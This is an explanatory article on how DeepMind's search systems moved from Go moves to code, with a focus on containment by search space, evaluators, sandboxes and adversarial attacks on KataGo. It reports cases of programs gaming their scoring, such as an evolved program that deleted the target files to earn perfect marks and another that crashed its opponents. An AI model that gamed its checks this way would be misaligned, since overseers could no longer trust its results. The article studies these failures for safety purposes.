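# Widening search spaces in DeepMind systems, from game moves to code

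## What a search space is and what it can rule out

In artificial intelligence, search means solving a problem by proposing possible answers and testing them. A system's search space is the set of answers it can propose. Between 2016 and 2026, Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, built a line of systems that use search, and their search spaces widened over that time. The earliest, AlphaGo, chose from a few hundred legal moves in the board game Go. Later systems proposed steps of mathematical proofs, and some now write whole computer programs, with a search space that includes almost anything a programmer could type.

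The main reason to widen a search space is that a system can only find what it can propose. But a narrow space also has an advantage, because a program that can only name a point on a board cannot send an email or delete a file, however badly it plays. How much this limit is worth depends on details that are easiest to see in a very small game.

### Nine cells

In noughts and crosses, two players take turns marking the cells of a three-by-three grid, and the first to fill a line of three wins. If the cells are numbered 1 to 9, a program can play by printing one number. Each number it could print is a candidate, so there are nine candidates on an empty board and seven after each side has moved once.

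The program also needs a procedure, called the evaluator, to tell good candidates from bad ones. Here the rules of the game supply the evaluator, which scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, treated this pairing of a generator and an evaluator as the general form of problem solving in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions.

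The rules only score finished games, however, and the program has to choose a move before the game ends. Tree search handles this by looking ahead. Suppose three cells are empty on the program's turn. The program tries each of the three in memory, then each of the opponent's two replies, then the last remaining cell, so the game can end in at most six ways. These branching sequences of moves form the tree. The program scores the endings and works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program.

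Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, write the same procedure as a formula. Let s be a position, A(s) the set of legal moves in it, and f(s, a) the position that results from playing move a. The value of an unfinished position under perfect play is then

v*(s) = the maximum, over all a in A(s), of −v*(f(s, a)).

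The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and the opponent's gain is the program's loss. When the game is over, v* is the result. A computer can complete this calculation for noughts and crosses from the empty board, since there are only 255,168 possible games. With perfect play on both sides, the result is a draw.

Go is far too big to search exhaustively. Players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and Silver and colleagues estimate that there are about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. They used two neural networks (adjustable mathematical functions that learn from examples) to make the tree manageable. A value network estimates how good a position is, so the search can stop there without playing the game to its end. A policy network rates how promising each move is, so the search can focus on a few branches.

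AlphaGo's policy and value networks affect which moves the search explores, but they don't add to the moves available to it. The policy network assigns probabilities only to legal moves, so if training had gone wrong, it would have recommended poor moves, but still legal ones.

Large language models (LLMs) are much less restricted generators. An LLM is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes one token at a time, where each token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The text can be a proof or a piece of code, which other software can then act on. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), LLMs usually act by producing a string of text that the environment parses and executes. The guide calls running code "the most expressive action type" of those it lists, ahead of calls to fixed tools and clicks on a screen.

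### Five limits

The search space is only one of the things that hold a search system in. Five limits are worth checking for each system:

1. The candidate set is everything the system can propose. In noughts and crosses it is the empty cells.
2. The model of consequences is whatever tells the search what follows from a choice. It can be a set of coded rules or a learned network, and a learned network can be wrong.
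3. The evaluator is the procedure that scores or accepts a candidate, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a test program.
4. The place of execution is where a candidate takes effect while the search is going on. For a move this is a picture of the board in the computer's memory. For code it is a real machine, preferably inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what running code can reach.
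5. The route from output to the world is what happens to the winning candidate afterwards: who or what acts on it, and whether anyone checks it first.

Textbook accounts of search cover roughly the first three. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, for instance, define a search problem by its initial state, the available actions, a transition model, a goal test and a path cost. This definition omits the place of execution and the route to the world. The slides' examples (a route across a map, a vacuum cleaner in two rooms) don't need them, because the whole search takes place on paper.

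Safety engineers care about these limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims used in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Its examples include the claim that a system "cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints", which limits where execution can happen, and the claim that it cannot send direct commands to industrial equipment, which limits how it can act on the world. Under its scheme, someone must provide evidence for such a claim by inspecting the mechanism behind it or trying to defeat it.

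### What the candidate set guarantees

Containment by search space guarantees that a system cannot output anything its designers left out of the candidate set. This is narrower than what "containment" means in much of the safety literature. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), for example, uses the word for any measure, inside or outside the system, that restricts an AI's effect on the world enough to deny it a decisive strategic advantage.

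Designers of search programs originally left candidates out to make the search faster. Newell and Simon give the example of solving AX + B = CX + D. A crude generator would produce numbers one after another and substitute each into the equation. A better one makes only changes that preserve the solution, such as subtracting CX from both sides, so most wrong expressions never have to be tested. The same method can also be used for containment, by leaving out dangerous candidates instead of useless ones. In either use, a generator that is too narrow may leave out the answer.

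The guarantee is attractive because it doesn't depend on how good the proposer is. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved such a guarantee mathematically for PocketFlow, a minimal framework that connects an LLM to files and tools through four kinds of action. They represented the model as a procedure with an empty body that may return any action of the permitted types, in any order. They showed that for every such sequence, the framework reads files only inside a set folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps. The proof doesn't depend on the model's training or intentions, so a more capable model cannot weaken it.

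The proof assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the framework. A fault in the underlying operating system could break that assumption, and a policy that omits a dangerous action will permit it. The result is also stronger when the interface offers less. If one of the actions is "run this command" or "execute this text as code", Moon and Varshney point out, the guarantee reduces to a guarantee about that one action. PocketFlow is a deliberately simple case, and they leave larger frameworks to future work.

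The guarantee does not ensure that the outputs are good. A program that picks empty cells at random satisfies it as fully as a perfect player does. The guarantee also does not correct a faulty evaluator. If the programmer mistypes the table of winning lines so that cells 1, 2 and 4 count as a line, the tree search will aim for those three cells and lose real games while making only legal moves.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what an output does after it leaves the system. For example, someone could wire cell 5 to a door lock. A system that can only print text can still print a falsehood, and Moon and Varshney say their method can't check for truthfulness or deception, because those depend on what the text means.

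A clearer case comes from a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, in which programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on a board without edges. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes it, based on accounts from the people involved. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, and its way of encoding moves allowed enormous coordinates. The evolved player opened with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant cell, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

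That player output only pairs of coordinates, as its designers had specified, but it still caused damage outside the game. On a board of nine fixed cells, it could not have named a distant cell. So even when a system searches only over game moves, it matters which moves the candidate set contains and how other software handles them.

### Size and reach

It is tempting to think that a small search space is safe and a large one is dangerous. The numbers don't support this.

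If each position offers b moves and a game lasts d moves, there are about b^d possible games. For Go, the figures from Silver and colleagues give 250^150, or about 10^360. Estimates based on longer games exceed 10^500. A program is also a sequence of choices. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a short program of 200 tokens is one of 32,000^200 possible texts, or about 10^900. Most of these texts would not run, but far too many would to go through one by one, since a valid program can be little more than a long quoted sentence that says almost anything.

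Nobody can list every possible game of Go or every possible program, so a search of either space has to sample. A machine that had checked a billion billion possibilities every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. The space of programs is far larger than the space of Go games, but the difference doesn't matter in practice to someone hoping to inspect every member in advance.

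| What the system chooses | Possibilities | What the choice can change |
|---|---|---|
| Open or close a valve | 2 | Whatever is connected to the valve |
| A game of noughts and crosses | 255,168 | Marks in nine cells |
| A game of chess | about 10^123 | Pieces on 64 squares |
| A game of Go | about 10^360 | Stones on 361 points |
| A 200-token program | about 10^900 | Whatever the machine running it permits |

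The size of a search space doesn't show how dangerous its outputs can be, and neither does their length. The valve has the smallest search space in the table, but it could be the most dangerous thing in a chemical plant. On a Linux machine, an eight-character command can delete a user's entire home folder. Go differs from code because a move, chosen from a fixed list of points, changes only the board, while a program can do whatever its execution environment permits, which may include reading files, opening network connections and starting other programs.

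The word "program" is too coarse to describe a search space. *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a search for a way to play noughts and crosses in which the candidates are formulas instead of cells. Each formula takes the contents of the nine cells and returns a score for the position, and the player makes whichever move leads to the best-scoring position. To evaluate a formula, the computer plays it against every possible series of replies and counts the games it loses. The number of possible formulas is infinite, so this search space is vastly bigger than the nine cells. But the formulas only do arithmetic on nine numbers, so they cannot open a file, and their scores are used only to choose a cell.

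Scoring candidates becomes risky when they can be written in a full programming language. A tree search can evaluate a bad move without anyone playing it, but an evaluator usually has to run a program to score it, so the program's effects occur before it has a score. A program can also alter its own evaluator, which no move on a Go board can do. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which evolving programs earned points for output that matched a set of target files. Perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, though the programs were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare against.

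No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it will cause harm. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports an argument for this by Alfonseca and colleagues. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. If T itself is harmless, the new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so a procedure that could always detect harm would also reveal whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program.

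The result is about arbitrary programs, so a designer can work around it by restricting the language, as with the formulas for noughts and crosses, or by refusing to run anything the checker cannot clear, which means rejecting some harmless programs. A sandbox works without predicting what a program will do, because it blocks access to everything outside it.

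## Searching legal moves with known rules: AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind introduced AlphaGo in January 2016 and followed it with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero by the end of 2017. All three programs choose from a list of legal moves and use the coded rules of the game to work out what each move leads to. In two years they went from beating the European Go champion to beating leading programs in three games.

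### One search, step by step

The exhaustive search that solves noughts and crosses would never finish in Go. AlphaGo and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead, which grows the tree one position at a time and spends most of its effort on the moves that look best so far. The version in AlphaGo Zero is the simplest to follow. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, describe it as a long series of simulations, each with the same steps:

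1. Selection. The program starts at the current position and picks the move with the highest score under the rule below. It repeats this at the next position, and so on, until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated yet.
2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree, along with a list of the legal moves there. Each move starts with zero visits and a prior probability, which is the neural network's first guess at how promising the move is.
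3. Evaluation. The same network estimates who is winning, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).
4. Backup. The program goes back along the path it took. For every move on the path it adds one to the visit count and works the new estimate into the move's average value. The sign flips at every other move, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The selection rule gives each move a in position s the score

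Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s)/(1+N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, and P(s,a) is the prior probability the network assigns to it. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move is visited more often.

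Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 100 visits, and c is 1. The square root of 100 is 10, which gives these scores:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.5 × 10 / 61 = 0.082 | 0.582 |
| B | 0.3 | 39 | 0.52 | 0.3 × 10 / 40 = 0.075 | 0.595 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 × 10 / 2 = 1.000 | 1.400 |

The next simulation explores C, even though C has the lowest average, because one visit is little evidence of its value. Suppose this simulation and the next two all explore C and return a poor value of 0.10. C's average drops to 0.175 and its score to 0.581, below B's current score of 0.596, so the search goes back to B.

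When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. If the search had stopped at the 100 visits in the table, it would have played A, although B has a slightly better average. (During training the program sometimes picks less-visited moves, to make its games more varied.)

This table has no rows for illegal moves because the search lists only the moves the rules allow when it expands a position. An illegal move therefore never gets a prior, a visit count or an average, so the search cannot select it.

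### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and move 37

The original AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks (Silver et al., 2016). Its policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. To evaluate a position, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with rollouts, in which a fast, crude policy plays the game to the end.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a stronger version with larger networks played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul and won 4–1. Hassabis (2016) reports in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's own account of the match, that AlphaGo lost the fourth game and that the fifth was close until the very end. Lee resigned the fifth game after 280 moves.

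The best-known move of the match is AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. In a scene from the documentary *AlphaGo*, which Google Arts & Culture reproduces, a speaker says that no experienced player would have made this move, and that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose it. The film is a weaker source than a paper, but the 2016 paper came out before the match and the 2017 paper doesn't give the figure.

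The selection rule shows how a search can arrive at such a move. If P is 0.0001, c is 1 and the search hasn't tried the move yet, the second term is 0.01 after 10,000 visits to the position and 0.1 after a million. It keeps growing for as long as the search ignores the move, so a low prior delays the first look but doesn't rule it out. Once the search has tried the move, good results raise Q, and Q can outweigh the prior. (AlphaGo's real settings differed from these, so the numbers don't tell us how long move 37 had to wait.)

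Search can select a move with a prior of one in ten thousand as long as the move is on the list of legal moves. AlphaGo surprised the experts with a move that the rules had always allowed but that its own policy network, trained on human games, rated as very unlikely. Google DeepMind quotes Lee Sedol as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until one of its moves changed his mind.

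### AlphaGo Zero drops the human games

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Its single network takes a position and returns both the move probabilities p and the value v. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random. It improves because the search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, and training then adjusts the network to match the search results more closely.

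For each position in a game against itself, the program records two things: π, the share of visits that the search gave each move, and z, the eventual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first part is smallest when the value estimate matches the result, and the second when the network's probabilities match the search's visits. In the three-move example, training would push the network towards 0.60 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.01 for C. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the next round of training better targets.

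The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. After 36 hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

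That score doesn't isolate the effect of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same network architecture and learning algorithm but started from human games and used handcrafted features and rollouts. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. The team also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

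AlphaGo Zero's strength still depended heavily on search. The larger version had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, but 3,055 when its network played its most probable move without search. The lower rating is slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

The paper lists all the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero kept:

- The rules. The program uses them to list the legal moves, to work out the position after each move, and to end and score games.
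- A scoring method called Tromp–Taylor, for training and for simulated games. Human scoring methods are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. Tournament games used Chinese rules.
- The shape of the board, since the network takes its input as a 19 by 19 image.
- Symmetry. A position means the same after rotation or reflection, and (apart from the points White gets for moving second) after swapping the colours.

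DeepMind's programs became much stronger without human games. They could still search only legal moves, because the human games had only affected which of those moves AlphaGo preferred.

AlphaGo Zero could choose from slightly more moves than earlier programs. According to the paper, all previous programs excluded moves that filled their own eyes, which are empty points that a group of stones surrounds and usually needs to survive. They left these moves out to save effort. AlphaGo Zero can make them, as the rules allow, and learned for itself when to avoid them.

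### AlphaZero adds chess and shogi

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and again to Go. They had to allow for draws and stopped using symmetry, because a rotated chess position isn't equivalent to the original. They trained a separate network for each game.

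AlphaZero then played 100-game matches in chess, shogi and Go against a leading program in each, with one minute per move. Against the chess program Stockfish it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Against the shogi program Elmo it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. In Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because it used its network to focus on far fewer, promising lines.

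Chess also shows more clearly that hand-written code limits the moves. For every position, AlphaZero's chess network outputs probabilities for 4,672 moves, made up of 73 ways for a piece to leave each of the 64 squares. Most of these moves are illegal in any particular position, and many would move a piece from an empty square. Code that applies the rules of chess sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The remaining moves are guaranteed to be legal only if that code is correct.

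The five limits are easy to state for these programs. The candidate set is the legal moves. The model of consequences is the coded rules, which are exact. MuZero, a later system, used a learned network instead. During the search, candidate moves are played only on a board in the computer's memory. The route from the program to the world is also short. In Seoul, a member of DeepMind's team placed AlphaGo's stones on the real board by hand.

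The evaluator is the weak point, because most simulations stop long before the game ends, when the rules would determine the result, and use the network's estimate instead. Silver and colleagues argued that MCTS handles errors in these estimates well because it averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel. But they cancel only if they differ between positions, and if the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way, averaging preserves the mistake.

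### Beating a superhuman program with legal moves

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported such a family in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which isn't a DeepMind system but learns and searches in much the same way as AlphaZero. Their attacking programs could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The team trained a new network to attack KataGo by playing games against a fixed copy of it. Like an ordinary self-play program, the attacker used tree search, but it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones as the attacker began to win, and later increased the amount of search KataGo used.

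The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead under Tromp–Taylor scoring. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, which played about as well as the original.

This defence shrank KataGo's candidate set, and it worked because the whole attack depended on one move that KataGo did not need. The team then trained a second attacker against the repaired KataGo. This attacker won with ordinary moves that designers could not remove from the game.

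In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The ring attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the team estimated KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

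The attacker is a weak Go player that human amateurs beat easily. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the method from the attacker's games and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several other strong Go programs the same way.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to correct its misjudgment of ring attacks by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which one was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network with a search of just 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

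Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. In the first, which ran for nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The second changed the type of network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. The team instead trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which doesn't have this structure. They rated it as strong as top human players when it searched heavily, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, calls it "just shy of superhuman".

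All the defended programs lost to newly trained ring attacks:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
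| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of FAR.AI's research on the institute's website. The win rates give only a rough ranking of the defences because the attackers differed in training method and duration. The newest network the team attacked dates from May 2024, so the results don't cover later KataGo networks.

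The defences made attacks harder. After the nine-round contest, for example, a fresh attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. KataGo was still vulnerable to new kinds of attack, however. One attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring at all. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating the board then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

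KataGo made only legal moves in all of these games, so its search space still contained it, and the direct damage was a lost game. But people also use KataGo to analyse their own games, and a player who trusts its 99% estimate in a ring position will learn something false. Restricting KataGo to legal moves doesn't prevent this, because the fault is in the evaluator.

Tseng and colleagues think a full defence may still be possible, because training KataGo to resist any one fixed attack takes little computing power. Finding enough different attacks to train on is harder. In the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. The team suggests looking for faster ways to generate attacks, or training against a varied population of opponents, since a program that only plays itself may never reach the positions it misjudges.

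## Planning with learned rules: MuZero

AlphaZero can look ahead in chess because its programmers gave it the rules. For most problems outside games, nobody has an exact set of rules to give it. David Silver of DeepMind said in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* that the real world is messy and "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works".

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns to predict the consequences of its moves. MuZero keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the coded rules inside it with neural networks. It therefore has a looser model of consequences than AlphaZero, but it can play the same moves.

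### Three learned functions

MuZero's model has three parts. Here k counts how many steps ahead the program is looking:

1. The representation function, s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), takes what the program has observed so far, such as recent board positions or frames of a video game. It returns a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the current situation.
2. The dynamics function, (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ), takes a hidden state and an action. It returns the reward it expects from the action and the next hidden state.
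3. The prediction function, (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ), takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value. AlphaZero's network does the same for real positions.

Suppose MuZero is playing Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. The function h turns the last 32 frames and actions into s₀. The search tries "left", and g returns a reward of 10 points and a new state s₁. A later simulation goes left again and then tries "up" from s₁. This time g returns a reward of 0 and a state s₂, and f estimates that s₂ is worth another 200 points. The simulation's estimate for going left is

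10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 200 = 208.8.

The factor 0.997 makes later points count slightly less. MuZero includes this estimate in the average for "left", rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and applies nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero. It runs 50 simulations without acting in the game itself, then picks an action according to the visit counts and sends it to the game.

To train the three functions, MuZero replays stretches of its own past games. It computes s₀ from the real observations at some time t, then feeds g the five actions that it actually took next. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce

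Σ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ)],

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The sum runs over the steps from k = 0 to 5, and each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction:

- The target for the reward r is u, the reward that the game really gave.
- The target for the value v is z. In board games z is the final result. In Atari games it is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows.
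- The target for the probabilities p is π, the search's visit shares, as in AlphaGo Zero.

As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the step from one hidden state to the next has no training target of its own. In Ms. Pac-Man, s₁ has to record where the ghosts are only as far as this helps to predict rewards, values and search results. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gets these quantities right, whatever else it leaves out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this idea with making MuZero an important bridge between planning and methods that learn values directly.

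### Legal moves only at the root

AlphaZero's search applies the coded rules at every position in the tree, but MuZero's search uses them only at the root, which is the real current position. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in an appendix that the search can look up the legal moves there, so it masks the illegal ones (sets their probabilities to zero). It does not mask moves deeper in the tree.

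If MuZero were playing noughts and crosses with four cells already full, its search would allow only the five empty cells as moves at the root. After the search tried cell 5, however, the next node would allow all nine cells, including cell 5. Only the learned probabilities would steer the search away from putting a second mark there.

MuZero's search can also continue past the end of a game. AlphaZero stops at a finished position and uses the true result, but MuZero always uses the network's estimate. Training treats a finished game as a state that no action can change, so the network should keep predicting the same result however far the search goes.

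MuZero trains only on games that contain no illegal moves, and according to the appendix, the network quickly stops predicting moves that never appear in them. Training therefore never corrects what the dynamics function g predicts after an illegal move. Because a low probability only delays a move, a long enough search will still try some illegal ones.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, found such moves in a real search tree. They trained their own versions of MuZero with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. One tree from Gomoku, a game of five in a row, included a stone on an occupied point and moves made after the game was over. The pictures of these states were blurry. In one branch, White completed a line of five after Black had already won, but the value estimate still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the estimates stayed accurate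 for about ten steps past the end of the game. States past the end took up more of the tree late in a game and in larger searches, because the search was running out of legal moves to explore.

MuZero always plays a move from the root of its search tree, so the moves it plays are legal as long as the game supplies a correct list. An illegal move deeper in the tree can only distort the estimates that MuZero uses to choose between legal ones. Containment by search space requires a check on the system's output, but MuZero shows that the planning behind that output can go unchecked. MuZero still depends on coded rules, since the game has to list the legal moves at each turn and score the finished games that MuZero learns from.

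### Results in board games and Atari

In Go, MuZero finished training slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although its network did less computation for each position. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave both programs up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training. With these longer searches, MuZero still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules.

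Atari games were a harder test for planning, because the program sees only the screen. Researchers score them on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. The table compares MuZero with two earlier programs, R2D2 and LASER, that learn which actions pay off without planning ahead:

| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
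| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each game by rerunning the search on old positions with the latest network. Standard MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. Despite its high averages, it did worse than the human testers in six games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored 0 and the human score was 4,753.

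Search also helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose only slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off, and MuZero played well even when it followed its policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that search may have helped less because the learned model is less accurate in Atari.

### How far the learned model can be trusted

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this accuracy directly. The researchers trained dozens of copies of MuZero on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned.

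MuZero's predictions were very accurate for the shortest sequences of actions and got worse as the sequences got longer, even when its own policy chose the actions. They were also worse for sequences that the policy was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made very inaccurate predictions about the better policies that the same copy of MuZero learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a better strategy if the model predicts the wrong reward for it.

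He and colleagues then stopped the policy from guiding the search by giving every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, to isolate what the model contributed. With the pole, the unguided search worked to some extent, but much less well than with the true rules. With the spacecraft and in Breakout, it failed completely. Restoring the policy's probabilities helped, and planning then beat the policy alone with the pole and the spacecraft, but not in Breakout.

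Besides saving time, MuZero's policy network therefore keeps the search near the kinds of moves that the model has learned from, where the model's predictions are more reliable. Unlike a mask, it doesn't guarantee that the search will exclude other moves.

Other studies point to the same weakness. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compared the hidden states that h computes from real observations with those that g predicts for the same moments. The two sets lay in completely different regions, and nothing in the training forces them to match. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that in tasks involving chance, even with a perfect model, the values that minimise MuZero's training error can differ from those that a correct one-step lookahead would give.

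Guei and colleagues studied why MuZero plays well despite these errors. In Go, its value estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging over many states cancels part of the error. In Pong, the errors tend to be in the same direction, and averaging made no significant difference. The ring attacks on KataGo exposed the same limit to averaging. Larger searches still improved play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

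The networks in this study were much smaller than DeepMind's, and its Go board was 9 by 9, so the exact thresholds may not carry over. But DeepMind's own Atari results also showed a slight decline in performance with very long searches. More search usually helps when the rules are exact, but with a learned model it can also spend more time in states that the model predicts incorrectly.

Much of the benefit of search may come during training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that search helped MuZero mainly by giving the policy network better targets to learn from and by producing more informative games. In situations MuZero hadn't trained on, search helped only slightly, and only if the model was highly accurate.

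### Compressing video for YouTube

The first large commercial use of MuZero relied on search in this way. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained it to choose a whole number from 0 to 255 for each frame of a video being compressed in VP9, a format that YouTube uses widely. A lower number preserves more detail but takes more data. Since the whole video has a target size, data used on one frame isn't available for later ones.

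Each frame has only 256 possible settings, but a five-second clip at 30 frames per second has 256¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, possible sequences of settings, roughly as many as the estimated number of games of Go. There are no coded rules for predicting how a setting will affect later frames, so a learned model suits the problem.

The team called its version MuZero-RC, for rate controller. For every training video and target size, it kept a running average of the program's past results and scored each new attempt as a win or a loss against it:

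- If the average and the new attempt are both within the target size, the attempt wins by having better picture quality.
- Otherwise, it wins by exceeding the target by less than the average did.

An attempt that produces a sharper picture therefore still loses if the video goes over a target that past attempts met. The team measured quality by PSNR, which compares the compressed picture with the original pixel by pixel. A second version, Augmented MuZero-RC, was also rewarded for saving data when it couldn't improve the picture.

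Mandhane and colleagues tested both on 3,062 five-second clips against libvpx, the standard open-source software for VP9:

| Controller | Data saved at equal PSNR | Videos over target size | Over by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | (baseline) | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| MuZero-RC | 4.72% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
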